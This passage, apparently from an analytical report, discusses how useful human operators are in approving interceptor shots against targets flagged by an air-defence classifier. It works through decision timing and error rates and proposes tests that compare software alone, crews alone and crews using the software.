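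Most of this loss is avoidable. The operator can approve the next target while the previous interceptor is still flying, so that the channel is never idle. That requires 40 decisions in four minutes, or one every six seconds, which is just possible if each takes five seconds. Decisions made at that pace may not amount to real oversight, which is the best argument for asking the operator about fewer objects.

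The other objection is that people may be no better than the software at telling weapons from decoys. Suppose an operator reviews all 23 flagged objects and rejects three of the four decoys, but also 10 per cent of the 19 weapons. This saves the interceptors that would have been fired at three decoys, but an average of 1.9 more weapons get through without being fired at. Unless interceptors are very scarce or the weapons very weak, the operator's veto has made the defence worse.

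An operator who sees only the classifier's label and the track can add little, because the software has already used both. Operators are more useful when they have information the software lacks, such as that four friendly fighters are returning or that an airliner left late. This is a reason for operators to focus on tracks that might be crewed aircraft and on the use of scarce interceptors, and to leave the sorting of small drones largely to the classifier and preset rules.

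Testers could measure how far this is true of real crews by playing the same recorded raids to the software alone, to crews alone and to crews using the software, then comparing missed weapons, false alarms and shots at friendly aircraft. None of the studies described here made this comparison. Jones and colleagues simulated an air defence with different degrees of automation, but listed the timing of human decisions and multiple simultaneous engagements as future work.
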